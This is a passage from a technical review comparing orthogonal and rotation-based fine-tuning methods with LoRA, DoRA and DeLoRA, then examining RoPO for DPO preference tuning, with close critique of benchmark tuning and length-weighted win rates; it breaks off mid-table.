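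The LOFT paper also retested HRA on mathematics, with a learning rate tuned for each method and about half a million trainable parameters. Strict HRA with two reflections scored 36.9% on GSM8K and LoRA scored 36.3%, in one run each. HRA's lead was much larger in the original HRA paper, but that paper used a larger parameter budget, and the strict version is not HRA's best.

Yuan and colleagues also tested forgetting. After training on mathematics, Llama-2 7B lost an average of 6.0% of its score on five other tests with LoRA and 1.8% with HRA. About two thirds of that gap comes from a coding test with 164 problems, of which the original model solved 21, the LoRA model 19 and the HRA model 22. On MMLU, a much larger test of knowledge, the score fell from 45.9 to 40.6 with LoRA and to 41.2 with HRA. HRA may forget slightly less, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

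### Other ways to build a rotation

A full rotation has too many free parameters, so each method is limited to a different small family of rotations. The comparison below uses typical settings for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

| Method | Setting | Trainable numbers | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-diagonal OFT | Blocks of 32 | 63,488 | Rotations within each group of 32 inputs |
| BOFT | 12 stages of pairs | 24,576 | Some rotations that mix all the inputs |
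| Givens rotations | One pair of inputs at a time | 1 per pair | Any rotation, with enough pairs |
| HRA | 8 reflections | 32,768 | Any rotation confined to 8 dimensions, which training chooses |
| HOFT | 8 reflections on each side | 65,536 | The same for inputs and outputs |
| PSOFT and LOFT | 46 dimensions | 1,035 | Any rotation within 46 dimensions, chosen before training |

BOFT, from the team behind OFT, lets inputs from different blocks mix by multiplying several sparse rotations in a "butterfly" pattern borrowed from the fast Fourier transform. With eight inputs, the first stage might rotate neighbors together, the second inputs two places apart, and the third inputs four places apart. Every output then depends on all eight inputs. In the HRA paper's tables, BOFT scored 28.8% on region maps against OFT's 27.1%, but its lead was only 0.1 points on GLUE and 0.5 on GSM8K.

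A Givens rotation is a two-dimensional rotation of two chosen inputs by an angle θ. It is the simplest building block, but a useful rotation needs a great many of them, and training has to store intermediate results for each stage. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation*, found that a Givens method called GOFT used 2.8 times as much memory as LoRA on one language task. BOFT has the same problem to a lesser degree.

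HOFT adds output-side reflections. With enough reflections on both sides, it can turn W into any matrix with the same singular values, but it no longer guarantees that the angles between neurons stay the same. In commonsense reasoning tests on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, where HOFT and LoRA had equal numbers of trainable parameters, HOFT's average score ranged from 0.3 points below LoRA's to 0.4 points above it.

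### Choosing where to rotate

PSOFT, which Wu and colleagues first called MOFT, rotates only within the principal subspace. In the notation W = UΣVᵀ, it takes the r largest singular values and inserts a small rotation T:

W′ = UᵣΣᵣTVᵣᵀ + the rest of W

T sits next to Vᵣᵀ, where it is an ordinary input-side rotation and preserves the angles between neurons. PiSSA, the LoRA variant that starts from the same directions, splits Σᵣ evenly between its two factors, and a rotation between those halves would change the angles. PSOFT also trains two sets of scaling factors, one on each side of T, so the version people use is only approximately a rotation.

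T has r(r − 1)/2 free parameters, regardless of layer size. On Llama-3.1 8B, PSOFT averaged 81.2% on commonsense questions with 2.75 million trainable parameters, LoRA 80.5% with 1.77 million, and BOFT 77.9% with 1.12 million. But PSOFT and LoRA adapted five types of matrix, while BOFT adapted only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. LoRA limited to three attention matrices scored 76.1%, so the choice of matrices explains much of the difference. Peak memory was 55.0 GB for PSOFT, 53.9 GB for LoRA on the same layers, and 79.4 GB for BOFT.

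The pretrained layer is strongest in the directions with the largest singular values, but a new task may require changes in other directions. LOFT chooses which subspace to rotate separately from how to rotate it. A very small rotation changes W by WQ, where Q is skew-symmetric. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the loss changes by the inner product of WᵀG with Q, and only the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG contributes. One version of LOFT therefore computes this part on a few batches of training data, picks the directions in which it is largest and keeps them fixed. Another version uses the top input directions of G itself.

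The choice of directions to rotate had a large effect. On GSM8K, with 128 dimensions per layer and three runs each, rotating the principal subspace gave 34.5%, while the two gradient-based choices each gave 39.6%. LoRA scored 36.3% in a single run, so whether rotation beat it depended on which directions were rotated. The adapter also has to store those directions. On the GLUE tasks, LOFT trained 0.07 million numbers but stored 3.9 million, compared with 1.3 million for LoRA.

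Zhao, Mishra and colleagues include a multilingual test that they describe as out-of-distribution. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B on instruction data in five languages, of which Swahili was the furthest from what the model had already learned, and measured the prediction error on held-out text. With learning rates tuned for each method, the error on Swahili was 1.317 for LOFT, 1.330 for PSOFT and 1.336 for LoRA with the same number of parameters. LOFT gave the correct next token about 2% more probability than LoRA. Because Swahili was part of the fine-tuning data, the test measures how well a method learns something unfamiliar and provides no evidence on whether a behavior learned in one setting carries over to another. The skew-symmetric method for choosing directions, which had done best on GLUE, had a higher average error over the five languages than the principal subspace.

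### Rotating the inputs instead

Early implementations of OFT multiplied W by R at every training step and then applied the product to the data. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the input and passes it through the frozen W, which gives the same output without computing WR. For an unrestricted R and an n × n W, computing WR takes about n³ multiplications, while rotating one input vector and applying W takes about 2n². The practical saving is much smaller than these formulas suggest, because a training batch contains thousands of input vectors and R is usually block-diagonal.

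With this change and a truncated series in the Cayley transform, Qiu and colleagues' OFTv2 needed about a third of the memory of the original OFT on Qwen2.5-7B. They claim training is up to ten times faster, but they measured a threefold speedup on that model. Hugging Face's *OFT* documentation recommends the truncated series for efficiency but warns that results may be slightly worse than with the exact transform.

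OFTv2 now trains at close to LoRA's speed. Fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on eight H100 chips took 15 minutes and 10 seconds with OFTv2 and 12 minutes and 10 seconds with LoRA. On quantized models, which store each frozen weight in about four bits, OFTv2 was 3% faster because it never needs to rotate the compressed weights.

Other rotation methods can still use a lot of memory. In the LOFT paper's mathematics experiment, peak memory was 26 GB for LOFT, 29 GB for PSOFT, 50 GB for LoRA, 63 GB for BOFT and 125 GB for HRA. HRA's high memory use probably comes more from its implementation than from its mathematics, because applying a reflection to an input x takes only one inner product and one subtraction, x − 2(uᵀx)u.

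Qiu and colleagues also report large gains in accuracy on quantized models. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on long mathematical solutions and tested it on seven benchmarks. It averaged 63.6% with OFTv2 and 47.3% with LoRA, compared with 48.7% before fine-tuning. The LoRA run is a weak baseline because it lowered the model's score. The team attributes this to unstable training, and a lower learning rate might have fixed it. On unquantized Llama-2 models, the two methods scored within a point of each other on GSM8K, and OFTv2 used less than half as many parameters.

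### What a rotation cannot express

No rotation can change W's singular values. A rotation can redirect a feature to a stronger channel, but it can't amplify that channel, so it can't double a layer's response to one feature while leaving its response to everything else unchanged.

Input-side rotation also can't make a layer produce an output that was previously impossible, because every column of WR is a combination of the columns of W. Suppose a layer has three neurons with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third output is always the sum of the first two, and input-side rotation can't change that. A rank-one LoRA update to the third neuron would break this relationship. The limit has no effect on a square matrix of full rank, because every output is already possible, but it matters in layers with more outputs than inputs, such as those in Llama-2 7B that expand 4,096 numbers to 11,008.

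These limits may have little effect in practice. Moreno Arcas and colleagues tested a version of HOFT with a trainable scale for each neuron, which allows the singular values to change. Adding the scale changed the average commonsense score by at most 0.3 points across their four models, raising it in two and lowering it in two.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rotations*, object to a different restriction, which is that a rotation is linear: it treats every input by the same fixed rule. Their method AuroOFT keeps OFTv2's rotation and adds a small nonlinear correction beside it. In simplified form,

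y = WRx + Bφ(Ax)

where A and B are thin matrices as in LoRA and φ is a nonlinear function. B starts at zero, so training begins from the same point as OFTv2. The combined layer is no longer orthogonal, and one can't merge the correction into W afterwards, so the finished model runs more slowly.

On six mathematics benchmarks, AuroOFT scored 0.4 to 2.7 points higher than OFTv2 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For models with 7 billion parameters, it scored 0.3 points lower on the base model and 5.6 points lower on the instruction-tuned one. AuroOFT also trains about 30% more parameters than OFTv2. Han and colleagues describe the comparison as matched, but their OFTv2 scores for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models are identical to those Qiu and colleagues published, which suggests they did not rerun OFTv2 on those models. They also did not test a linear correction of the same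 size. Such a correction would also let the singular values change, so the gains on small models don't show that nonlinearity caused the improvement.

### A shared benchmark

Most of these comparisons come from teams with their own method to promote. Hugging Face, which maintains the software library that implements many of these methods, runs a benchmark with the same model, data and code for every method. According to its *Beyond LoRA* (June 2026), OFT, implemented as OFTv2, beat LoRA at teaching the image generator FLUX.2-klein to draw a particular toy cat. OFT scored 0.708 for likeness and used 9.0 GB of memory at its peak, compared with 0.697 and 10.0 GB for LoRA.

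On the GSM8K mathematics test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 48.1% with ordinary LoRA and 53.2% with a variant that only scales the update differently. The article gives no mathematics score for OFT and no scores at all for BOFT. The benchmark's results page, Hugging Face's *PEFT method comparison*, also reports forgetting, measured by prediction error on a sample of Wikipedia text. Hugging Face acknowledges that its settings may favor some methods, since nobody has tuned all of them exhaustively. The five-point difference between the two ways of scaling LoRA is larger than many of the leads that papers report for rotation.

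LoRA's popularity is a practical advantage. Of 20,834 model descriptions on Hugging Face that mention exactly one method of this kind, 98.4% mention LoRA, and some widely used software for running models accepts only LoRA adapters. An HRA adapter with r reflections can be rewritten exactly as a LoRA adapter of rank r, using the formula above. Block-diagonal OFT generally has no exact low-rank form, so its users have to merge the rotation into the weights or use an approximation.

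## Adapters that separate direction from size

An input-side rotation changes the direction of each neuron's weights but not their length. LoRA changes both through the same two matrices, B and A. Decoupled adapters also add a low-rank matrix, but they learn direction and size through separate parameters. If part of the benefit of rotation comes from controlling the size of the change, an additive method that controls it should get that part too.

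### DoRA

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, split each column of W into a length and a direction. Column j holds the weights that connect input j to all the neurons. If wⱼ is that column and (BA)ⱼ is the matching column of LoRA's correction, the new column is

w′ⱼ = mⱼ (wⱼ + (BA)ⱼ) / ‖wⱼ + (BA)ⱼ‖

The trainable number mⱼ is the new column's length because it multiplies a vector of length one. Training starts with B at zero and mⱼ at ‖wⱼ‖, so the model is initially unchanged.

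Suppose a weight column is (3, 4), with length 5, and LoRA adds (2, 8), giving (5, 12), with length 13. DoRA keeps the new direction but sets the length to a learned value, mⱼ. If mⱼ is still 5, the result is about (1.92, 4.62).

In matrix form, DoRA is W′ = (W + BA)D, where D is a diagonal matrix that rescales the inputs. DoRA therefore combines an additive update with multiplication by a scaling matrix, whereas OFT multiplies by a rotation. If the lengths mⱼ never changed, DoRA would preserve the length of every column, as an output-side rotation does, but it could still change the angles between columns.

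For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, DoRA's lengths add only 4,096 trainable numbers to LoRA's 65,536, and one can merge the result into W after training. Memory use can increase more. *CrossVLA* (2026), which adapts a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, reports peak memory of 26.2 GB with DoRA and 17.9 GB with LoRA, in an implementation that builds the whole adapted matrix on every pass.

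Liu and colleagues got the idea for DoRA by fine-tuning VL-BART, a model that handles images and text, and measuring how much the columns of its attention matrices changed in length and in direction. Across layers and training steps, the correlation between the two changes was 0.83 for LoRA and −0.62 for full fine-tuning. LoRA tended to change both a lot or both a little, while full fine-tuning often changed one a lot and the other only a little. The correlation for DoRA was −0.31, which the team took as a sign that DoRA learns more like full fine-tuning.

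That hypothesis is reasonable, but resembling full fine-tuning does not always help. When the same team trained a chatbot to answer questions about images, full fine-tuning had the lowest average score, at 66.5, compared with 66.9 for LoRA and 67.6 for DoRA.

DoRA's best-known results are on eight tests of commonsense reasoning, where it raised the average over LoRA from 74.7% to 78.4% on LLaMA-7B and from 80.8% to 85.2% on Llama-3 8B. However, the team adjusted the learning rate for DoRA but used an earlier paper's settings for LoRA.

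The gap was much larger at low ranks. At rank 8, DoRA scored 78.0% and LoRA 40.7%. The individual scores suggest that LoRA's training had broken down, so the gap may not mean that DoRA makes better use of a small number of parameters. At rank 4, LoRA scored 2.3% on a set of yes-or-no questions, but a model that had merely learned too little would still guess and get about half of them right. LoRA's score also fell from 74.7% to 65.8% when its rank rose from 32 to 64. DoRA was more stable in these runs, though it also had some scores at or below chance.

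DoRA has since become a common baseline, including in studies of preference tuning and of whether fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. Newer methods also build on it. For example, *ChainDoRA* (2026) keeps the split between length and direction but compresses the matrices that learn the direction.

### DeLoRA's bound

DoRA normalizes the finished weights. Bini, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *DeLoRA*, normalize the change instead. LoRA's correction BA is a sum of r rank-one pieces bᵢaᵢᵀ, where bᵢ is a column of B and aᵢᵀ is a row of A. DeLoRA scales each piece to size one and then sets the size of the whole correction separately:

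W′ = W + (λ‖W‖/r) Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ / (‖bᵢ‖‖aᵢ‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the size of the pretrained matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ is one trainable number per matrix. Each of the r pieces has size one, so their sum has size at most r, and the correction has size at most λ‖W‖. The learning rate for A and B does not appear in this limit.

For example, let W have rows (6, 0) and (0, 8), so that its size is 10, and use a rank-one adapter with a = (1, 0). Suppose that a suitable learning rate takes b to (0.3, 0.4), and that a rate ten or a hundred times higher takes it ten or a hundred times as far. With λ = 0.1, and with DoRA's lengths held at their starting values, the same a and b would change W by these amounts:

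| Learning rate | b | LoRA | DoRA | DeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 10 times higher | (3, 4) | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 100 times higher | (30, 40) | 50 | 4.9 | 1 |

LoRA's change grows in proportion to the learning rate until it is much larger than W. DeLoRA's change stays at size 1, because scaling b to length one gives (0.6, 0.8) at every learning rate. DoRA's change also levels off, because a column that keeps its length can at most reverse direction. But that limit is twice the size of W, which is far too loose to preserve the model's pretrained knowledge.

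DeLoRA can't start with B at zero, because it would have to divide by zero. It instead starts from random factors and subtracts their initial contribution from W. The distance from the pretrained weights is therefore the size of the difference between two corrections. This weakens DeLoRA's guarantee, since in the example that distance could reach 2 rather than 1.

The bound can also grow, because λ is trainable. Bini and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the weights did not grow out of control in practice, even when they raised the learning rate of λ. For Llama-2 7B, however, they started λ at 8. Taken literally, the published formula would then let the correction grow to eight times the size of W. Either the bound did not limit the correction in that experiment, or they scaled it differently from the formula.

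### How robust DeLoRA is

Bini and colleagues tested robustness to higher learning rates by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to draw a particular subject. They found the best learning rate for each method at rank 16, which was 0.0006 for LoRA and DoRA and 0.02 for DeLoRA, and then raised it. By four times the best rate, images from LoRA and DoRA had lost likeness to the subject. DeLoRA was about as robust as the relaxed version of ETHER, the team's earlier reflection method, and scored higher.

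In one attention matrix, LoRA's distance from the pretrained weights kept growing with the learning rate. DoRA's distance stopped growing beyond eight times the best learning rate, much as in the example above, but its pictures did not improve. Freezing DoRA's lengths didn't make it more robust either, and at high learning rates the weights moved even further.

Long training gave a similar result. Scores usually peaked between 1,000 and 1,400 steps. The LoRA and DoRA weights kept drifting after that, while the DeLoRA weights moved quickly to their boundary and stayed there. In sample pictures from runs of up to 2,600 steps, visible damage appeared earlier with LoRA than with DeLoRA. These pictures are weaker evidence than scores because they are selected examples.

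With each method at its best settings, the advantage disappeared. Over 30 subjects and three seeds, average likeness was 0.686 for LoRA, 0.687 for DoRA and 0.686 for DeLoRA. DeLoRA also varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0056 against 0.0012 for LoRA. (All three beat the 0.652 that OFT scored in the *ETHER* experiments with more than three times as many trainable parameters, but nobody retuned OFT for this comparison.)

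DeLoRA did better on language. After instruction training, Llama-2 7B averaged 41.4% on four tests with DeLoRA, 40.7% with DoRA and 40.2% with LoRA. But the team chose its settings by their average on these same four tests, and it took LoRA's score from its earlier paper. On the GLUE language-understanding tasks, DeLoRA averaged 85.6 and LoRA 84.7. More than half of that gap came from one task, on which LoRA's scores varied by several points between seeds.

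### Borrowing an advantage from multiplication

The DeLoRA experiment most relevant to the dispute about rotation starts with LoRA and adds DeLoRA's changes one at a time. LoRA scored 0.674 for likeness on three subjects. Normalizing the rank-one terms of the update and bounding their sum raised the score to 0.682, and making the bound proportional to ‖W‖ raised it to 0.701.

Bini and colleagues added the factor ‖W‖ to imitate multiplicative methods, which automatically make larger changes in layers with larger weights. LoRA's updates do not automatically scale with the weights, and weight sizes vary systematically between the layers of Stable Diffusion. A multiplicative version of DeLoRA scored 0.696, better than the additive version without the factor and slightly worse than the additive version with it.

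The factor also helped when the model had to follow a map of regions, raising the overlap from 25.7% to 26.1%. The multiplicative version scored 25.6%, no better than the additive version without the factor. These differences are small, and three subjects are too few to rank the methods with confidence. Still, the gain on both tasks suggests that some of OFT's success on image generators may come from matching the size of the change to each layer, which an additive method can do just as well.

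A bound can also be too tight. One-sided ETHER+, which has a fixed bound, scored 0.624 on the three subjects, and making the bound adjustable raised the score to 0.678. Fixing the bound in advance makes a method more robust, but the method may learn less because the best bound depends on the task.

### What remains after tuning the learning rate

DoRA's original results don't show how much of its lead came from better tuning. Lee and colleagues included DoRA but not DeLoRA in their comparison of LoRA with nine variants, discussed earlier. They trained four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters on mathematics, commonsense questions, code and instruction following. They tried up to 16 learning rates per method, and for some combinations also varied the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and the rank.

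On Qwen3-0.6B, the ten methods' best mathematics scores differed by at most 0.84 percentage points. The team also compared LoRA with four variants, including DoRA, on the two Llama-2 models, where the largest gap was 1.8 points. The gap between best scores exceeded two points only on code at rank 4, where it was 2.15.

The full results for Gemma-3-1B are more informative than the best scores. These are its average mathematics scores over three runs at rank 128, with 64 examples per step:

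| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | DoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00011 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| 0.00036 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| 0.0036 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two columns are nearly the same. DoRA had no meaningful advantage at its best learning rate and was no less sensitive than LoRA to a bad one. With 128 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.002, it was less reliable, averaging 12.9% with a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 17.0% and 2.7 points for LoRA. This fits Bini and colleagues' finding that DoRA and LoRA begin to fail at about the same multiple of their best learning rate.

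DoRA kept some of its advantage at low rank after learning rates were tuned. At rank 8, it beat LoRA by 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.95 points on code, compared with 37 points in the original paper. The models and tasks differ, so these gaps aren't directly comparable, but most of the original gap probably came from failing to train LoRA properly.

Such failures may be common, because fewer than 30% of the 64 papers that Lee and colleagues surveyed tried at least three learning rates for plain LoRA. Only one examined learning rate, batch size and rank together. They report that the DeLoRA paper tuned LoRA's learning rate, but the DoRA, BOFT and HRA papers did not.

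He, Ye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (January 2026). They ran more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on 22 tasks in language generation, language understanding and image classification. The learning rate mattered more than any other setting, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. Lee and colleagues note that this study used only one size of language model and a fixed rank and training duration, so their own experiments add some breadth.

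Neither result shows whether rotation's best achievable performance is higher than LoRA's. Lee and colleagues left out BOFT, the butterfly version of OFT, because its two structural settings would have multiplied the number of runs. Their study gives reason to doubt untuned comparisons between OFT and LoRA, but it doesn't show how tuning would change them. The closest evidence on that comes from Li, Lu and Liu, who tuned OFT's learning rate and found no consistent advantage.

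### Best score and robustness

A method's best score and its tolerance of a badly chosen learning rate are separate properties. DeLoRA tied with LoRA on likeness when both were well tuned and did better when both learning rates were too high. The same distinction appears with PiSSA, which does not separate direction from size. On Llama-2 7B, PiSSA reached its best score at a lower learning rate than LoRA did, but at a rate of 0.0011 it still scored 27.8% on mathematics and 26.9% on code, while each of the other methods fell to nearly zero on at least one.

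Robustness is useful because a full search over learning rates can take many times as much compute as the final training run. It matters even more when there is no good score to tune against. For example, someone who edits a model's honesty may be able to measure success on the training topic but not in the situations that matter later. A method that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values limits the damage from a wrong guess, provided the allowed distance is sensible.

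A robust method will also tend to outperform others when nobody tunes the learning rate. Readers can easily mistake this for evidence that it would perform better with tuning too.

### Model geometry or easier training

One explanation for the success of decoupled adapters is that the direction of a weight vector determines what it responds to and its length determines how strongly, so an adapter that treats them separately fits the structure of the model. *CrossVLA* argues for DoRA on similar grounds, saying that the direction encodes what the model learned about images and language in pretraining, and that DoRA can preserve it while the lengths adjust. But DoRA also trains the directions, and uses nearly all of its trainable parameters to do so.

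The other explanation is that separate parameters make training easier. In LoRA, the same learning rate affects both the direction and the size of the change to the weights, and a rate that suits one may not suit the other. Separate parameters would help the optimizer even if direction and size had no special meaning inside the network.

If DoRA helps because it matches the structure of the model, it should find better solutions and keep its lead after tuning. Easier training, the other explanation, should help mainly when the settings are poor. The results so far favor easier training, since DoRA's lead mostly disappears with tuning and DeLoRA's clearest advantage is at learning rates that are too high.

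The geometric account also leaves unclear which directions matter. DoRA's formula gives each input column a length, *CrossVLA* describes one length per output neuron, and DeLoRA normalizes pieces of the update and leaves the directions of W's columns alone. *MAP* (2025), which introduces a competing method, argues that matrix theory gives no reason to treat the column as the unit that has a direction. When such different decompositions all work about equally well, their success is poor evidence for any one of them.

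It is also unclear whether learning the lengths is what helps. When Bini and colleagues froze DoRA's lengths, its likeness score changed by only 0.002. However, when Liu and colleagues trained directions in only three attention matrices but lengths in all the layers, LLaMA-7B still averaged 77.5%, compared with 78.1% for a version with twice as many trainable parameters. Adjusting lengths may therefore be enough in the other layers, but they would also have needed a run with those layers frozen to establish this.

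It is also unclear why DoRA would be easier to train. Liu and colleagues show that the exact gradient of DoRA's formula has no component along a column's own direction, so B and A receive no signal to change the column's length. They argue that this makes optimization better behaved. But computing that gradient takes extra memory, so their main experiments treat the length in the denominator as a constant, which removes this effect. On LLaMA-7B, this reduced memory from 37.3 to 28.2 GB and lowered the average score only from 78.3% to 78.1%, so that part of the gradient is probably not what helps DoRA.

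The optimization explanation is more specific for PiSSA, which starts from the principal subspace of W. Lee and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss at the start of training and found it about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA. In standard theory, the best learning rate falls as curvature rises, and PiSSA's best rate on Qwen3-0.6B was about ten times lower than LoRA's. PiSSA therefore learns faster when both methods use the same low rate, which makes it appear to be the better method. Lee and colleagues did not measure this curvature for DoRA during training, so the finding does not directly explain DoRA's results.

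The two explanations could both be true, since a parameterization might be easy to train because it fits the model. The tuned comparisons also measure performance only on the kind of task the model was trained for. If separating direction from size helped a model keep old abilities or apply a new behavior in unfamiliar situations, two methods could have the same best score and still differ in ways that matter for changing behavior.

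## Preference tuning by rotation

Most of the comparisons so far involve teaching a model a task, such as drawing a particular cat or solving school mathematics. Preference tuning uses examples of better and worse answers to change how a language model answers in general. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) applied rotation to preference tuning in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, with a method called RoPO. They argued that the usual training method disturbs the arrangement of a model's neurons, and that rotation prevents this. A year later, largely the same team changed how they build the rotation and tested the method more widely in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025).

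### How DPO suppresses rejected answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning, and it keeps a frozen copy of that model as a reference. For each pair it computes

Δ = log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

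where π is the probability the model now gives to the whole answer and π₀ is the reference model's probability. The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference, and a lower β pushes it much further away. The model's implied confidence that the chosen answer is better is σ(βΔ), which reaches 90% when βΔ is about 2.2. To reach that level, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has to grow by a factor of about 1,500 with β = 0.3 and about 3.5 billion with β = 0.1. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO became popular only some months after its release in May 2023, once researchers had worked out that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.

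Training can increase the ratio by making the chosen answer more likely or the rejected one less likely. Yang and colleagues say that DPO relies on making the rejected answer less likely because a probability can't exceed one. But any particular long answer has a probability far below one, so this limit is probably not the real obstacle. The loss depends only on the ratio, so both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. They saw both probabilities fall on held-out data in their later experiments.

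DPO can also suppress good qualities of rejected answers, such as ending at a sensible point. After DPO, Mistral-7B's answers on one benchmark were 71% longer on average.

### A lower β and larger energy changes

The RoPO team suspected that DPO damages knowledge stored in the angles between neurons. To check, they trained models with several values of β and summed the absolute changes in each layer's hyperspherical energy. The total was generally larger when β was lower. At β = 0.1, the energy rose in the middle and upper layers, most clearly in the attention layers' query and value matrices, and fluctuated in the lower layers.

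As with OFT's measurements on image generators, this doesn't show that the energy change causes the damage. A lower β permits more change of every kind, so testing for causation would require comparing models that had changed by the same amount but differed in energy.

The later paper also reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered the energy while DPO raised it. It interprets the decrease as a sign of learning and the increase as a sign of collapse. But if a model's knowledge lies in the existing angles, lowering the energy disturbs them too, so the argument needs an independent reason to consider a decrease harmless. Damage also may not increase steadily as β falls. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that capability loss under DPO is non-monotonic in β and can persist.

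### What RoPO trains

The 2024 paper writes RoPO's update as m·(RW), where R is a rotation and m is a vector of trainable lengths. Read literally, with W multiplying the input, this is an output-side rotation, which would not preserve the energy. But the team stores neurons as columns, and their 2025 formula includes the transpose that this convention requires. In the notation used here, RoPO computes

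y = MWRx

where M is a diagonal matrix with the numbers in m on its diagonal. R is then an input-side rotation and M stretches or shrinks each neuron without turning it. The energy ignores neurons' lengths, so it stays constant, as the team claims. The singular values can change, however, so RoPO is not a pure rotation.

The parameter count suggests that the original experiments also rotated the inputs. The team adapted only the query and value matrices. In Llama-3-8B, both have 4,096 inputs, but the value matrices have only 1,024 outputs. Input-side rotations plus one length per neuron require 688,000 trainable parameters over 32 layers, or 0.0086% of the model, which matches the share the team reports. Output-side rotations would bring the share to about 0.006%.

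R consists of Givens rotations with trainable angles. The first stage rotates inputs 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 together, and so on. The second stage shifts the pairs by one, to 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Two more stages repeat this pattern with the direction of rotation reversed. All angles start at zero, so the model is initially unchanged.

For a matrix with d inputs and n outputs, RoPO trains 2(d − 1) angles and n lengths, or about 3d parameters if the matrix is square. For the same square matrix, LoRA trains 8d parameters at rank 4 and 32d at rank 16. With d = 4,096, RoPO trains 12,286 parameters, while LoRA trains 32,768 at rank 4 and 131,072 at rank 16.

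Each stage of this arrangement passes information at most one position along, so four stages can only mix inputs within four places of each other. The arrangement therefore can't turn every vector into every other vector of the same length, although the team claims it can. The 2025 version replaces the two reversed stages with a pair of Householder reflections, which can mix all the inputs, and needs about 4d numbers. On Llama-3-8B, removing the reflections from that version lowered its MT-Bench score from 28.3 to 16.8, while removing the Givens rotations lowered it only to 22.6.

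### Win rates and answer length

The 2024 experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. After supervised fine-tuning on conversations, each model was trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The team then tested both models on AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions), Arena-Hard (500) and MT-Bench (80). GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one by GPT-4, in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second position.

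Because GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, the team multiplied each win rate by the average length of GPT-4's answers divided by the average length of the method's own. These are the resulting length-weighted win rates, with the mean of each row added:

| Method | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Mistral: MT-Bench | Llama-3: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3: Arena-Hard | Llama-3: MT-Bench | Mean |
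|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 4.15 | 5.40 | 12.81 | 7.54 | 8.70 | 14.10 | 8.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 10.19 | 14.71 | 14.78 | 10.75 | 15.35 | 20.86 | 14.4 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.01 | 11.21 | 15.98 | 10.53 | 14.34 | 12.14 | 12.4 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 10.01 | 11.63 | 17.71 | 10.04 | 16.50 | 13.40 | 13.2 |
| DoRA, rank 4 | 10.59 | 14.88 | 17.03 | 9.03 | 15.49 | 20.70 | 14.6 |
| RoPO | 13.03 | 15.85 | 22.84 | 11.38 | 18.63 | 26.20 | 18.0 |

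RoPO has the highest score in every column, but the length weighting strongly favors short answers. A model that wins just as often with answers half as long gets twice the score. Multiplying each score by the method's average answer length undoes the weighting, apart from a constant that all methods share on a given benchmark. Full DPO then beats RoPO in four of the six columns, by 1.5% to 6.4%, while RoPO wins the other two by 17% and 20%. Much of RoPO's apparent lead over full DPO therefore comes from giving shorter answers, which may still be an improvement because readers generally don't want padding.

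The length weighting does not explain RoPO's lead over LoRA. Without it, RoPO still beats rank-16 LoRA in all six columns, by 12% to 99%. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral's answers also grew less with rank-16 LoRA (24%) than with RoPO (31%). The team says the two methods' answers were about equally diverse.

A low learning rate may better explain LoRA's low scores. The team used a rate of 0.00002 for LoRA and DoRA and 0.001 for RoPO, though these rates aren't directly comparable. The team describes an elaborate hyperparameter search but lists no other learning rate for LoRA. On MT-Bench, both LoRA versions of Llama-3 scored below the model before preference tuning, which suggests that they learned too little. Too low a rate can hurt LoRA badly. On GLUE, He and colleagues saw its average score rise from 55.2 at the lowest rate they tried to 79.7 at 0.0001.

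RoPO has its largest leads on MT-Bench, which is also the noisiest of the three benchmarks. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a win rate of 20% has a standard error of about 4.5 points before any length weighting. On Mistral, RoPO leads rank-16 LoRA by 5.1 points.

The 2025 paper adds AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if answer length made no difference. On Mistral, RoPO scored 11.4, full DPO 9.7 and LoRA 6.2. But SamPO, which changes DPO's loss to remove its bias toward long answers and involves no rotation, scored 11.2. On Llama-2 13B, RoPO scored 8.9 and the best alternative 8.4. Human annotators also compared answers from Llama-3-8B, and the paper reports that they favored RoPO by a statistically significant margin.

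### Rotation without the length vector

The team also removed or changed parts of the original RoPO. These are the mean length-weighted win rates over the same six columns:

| Version | Mean | Keeps the energy constant |
|---|---|---|
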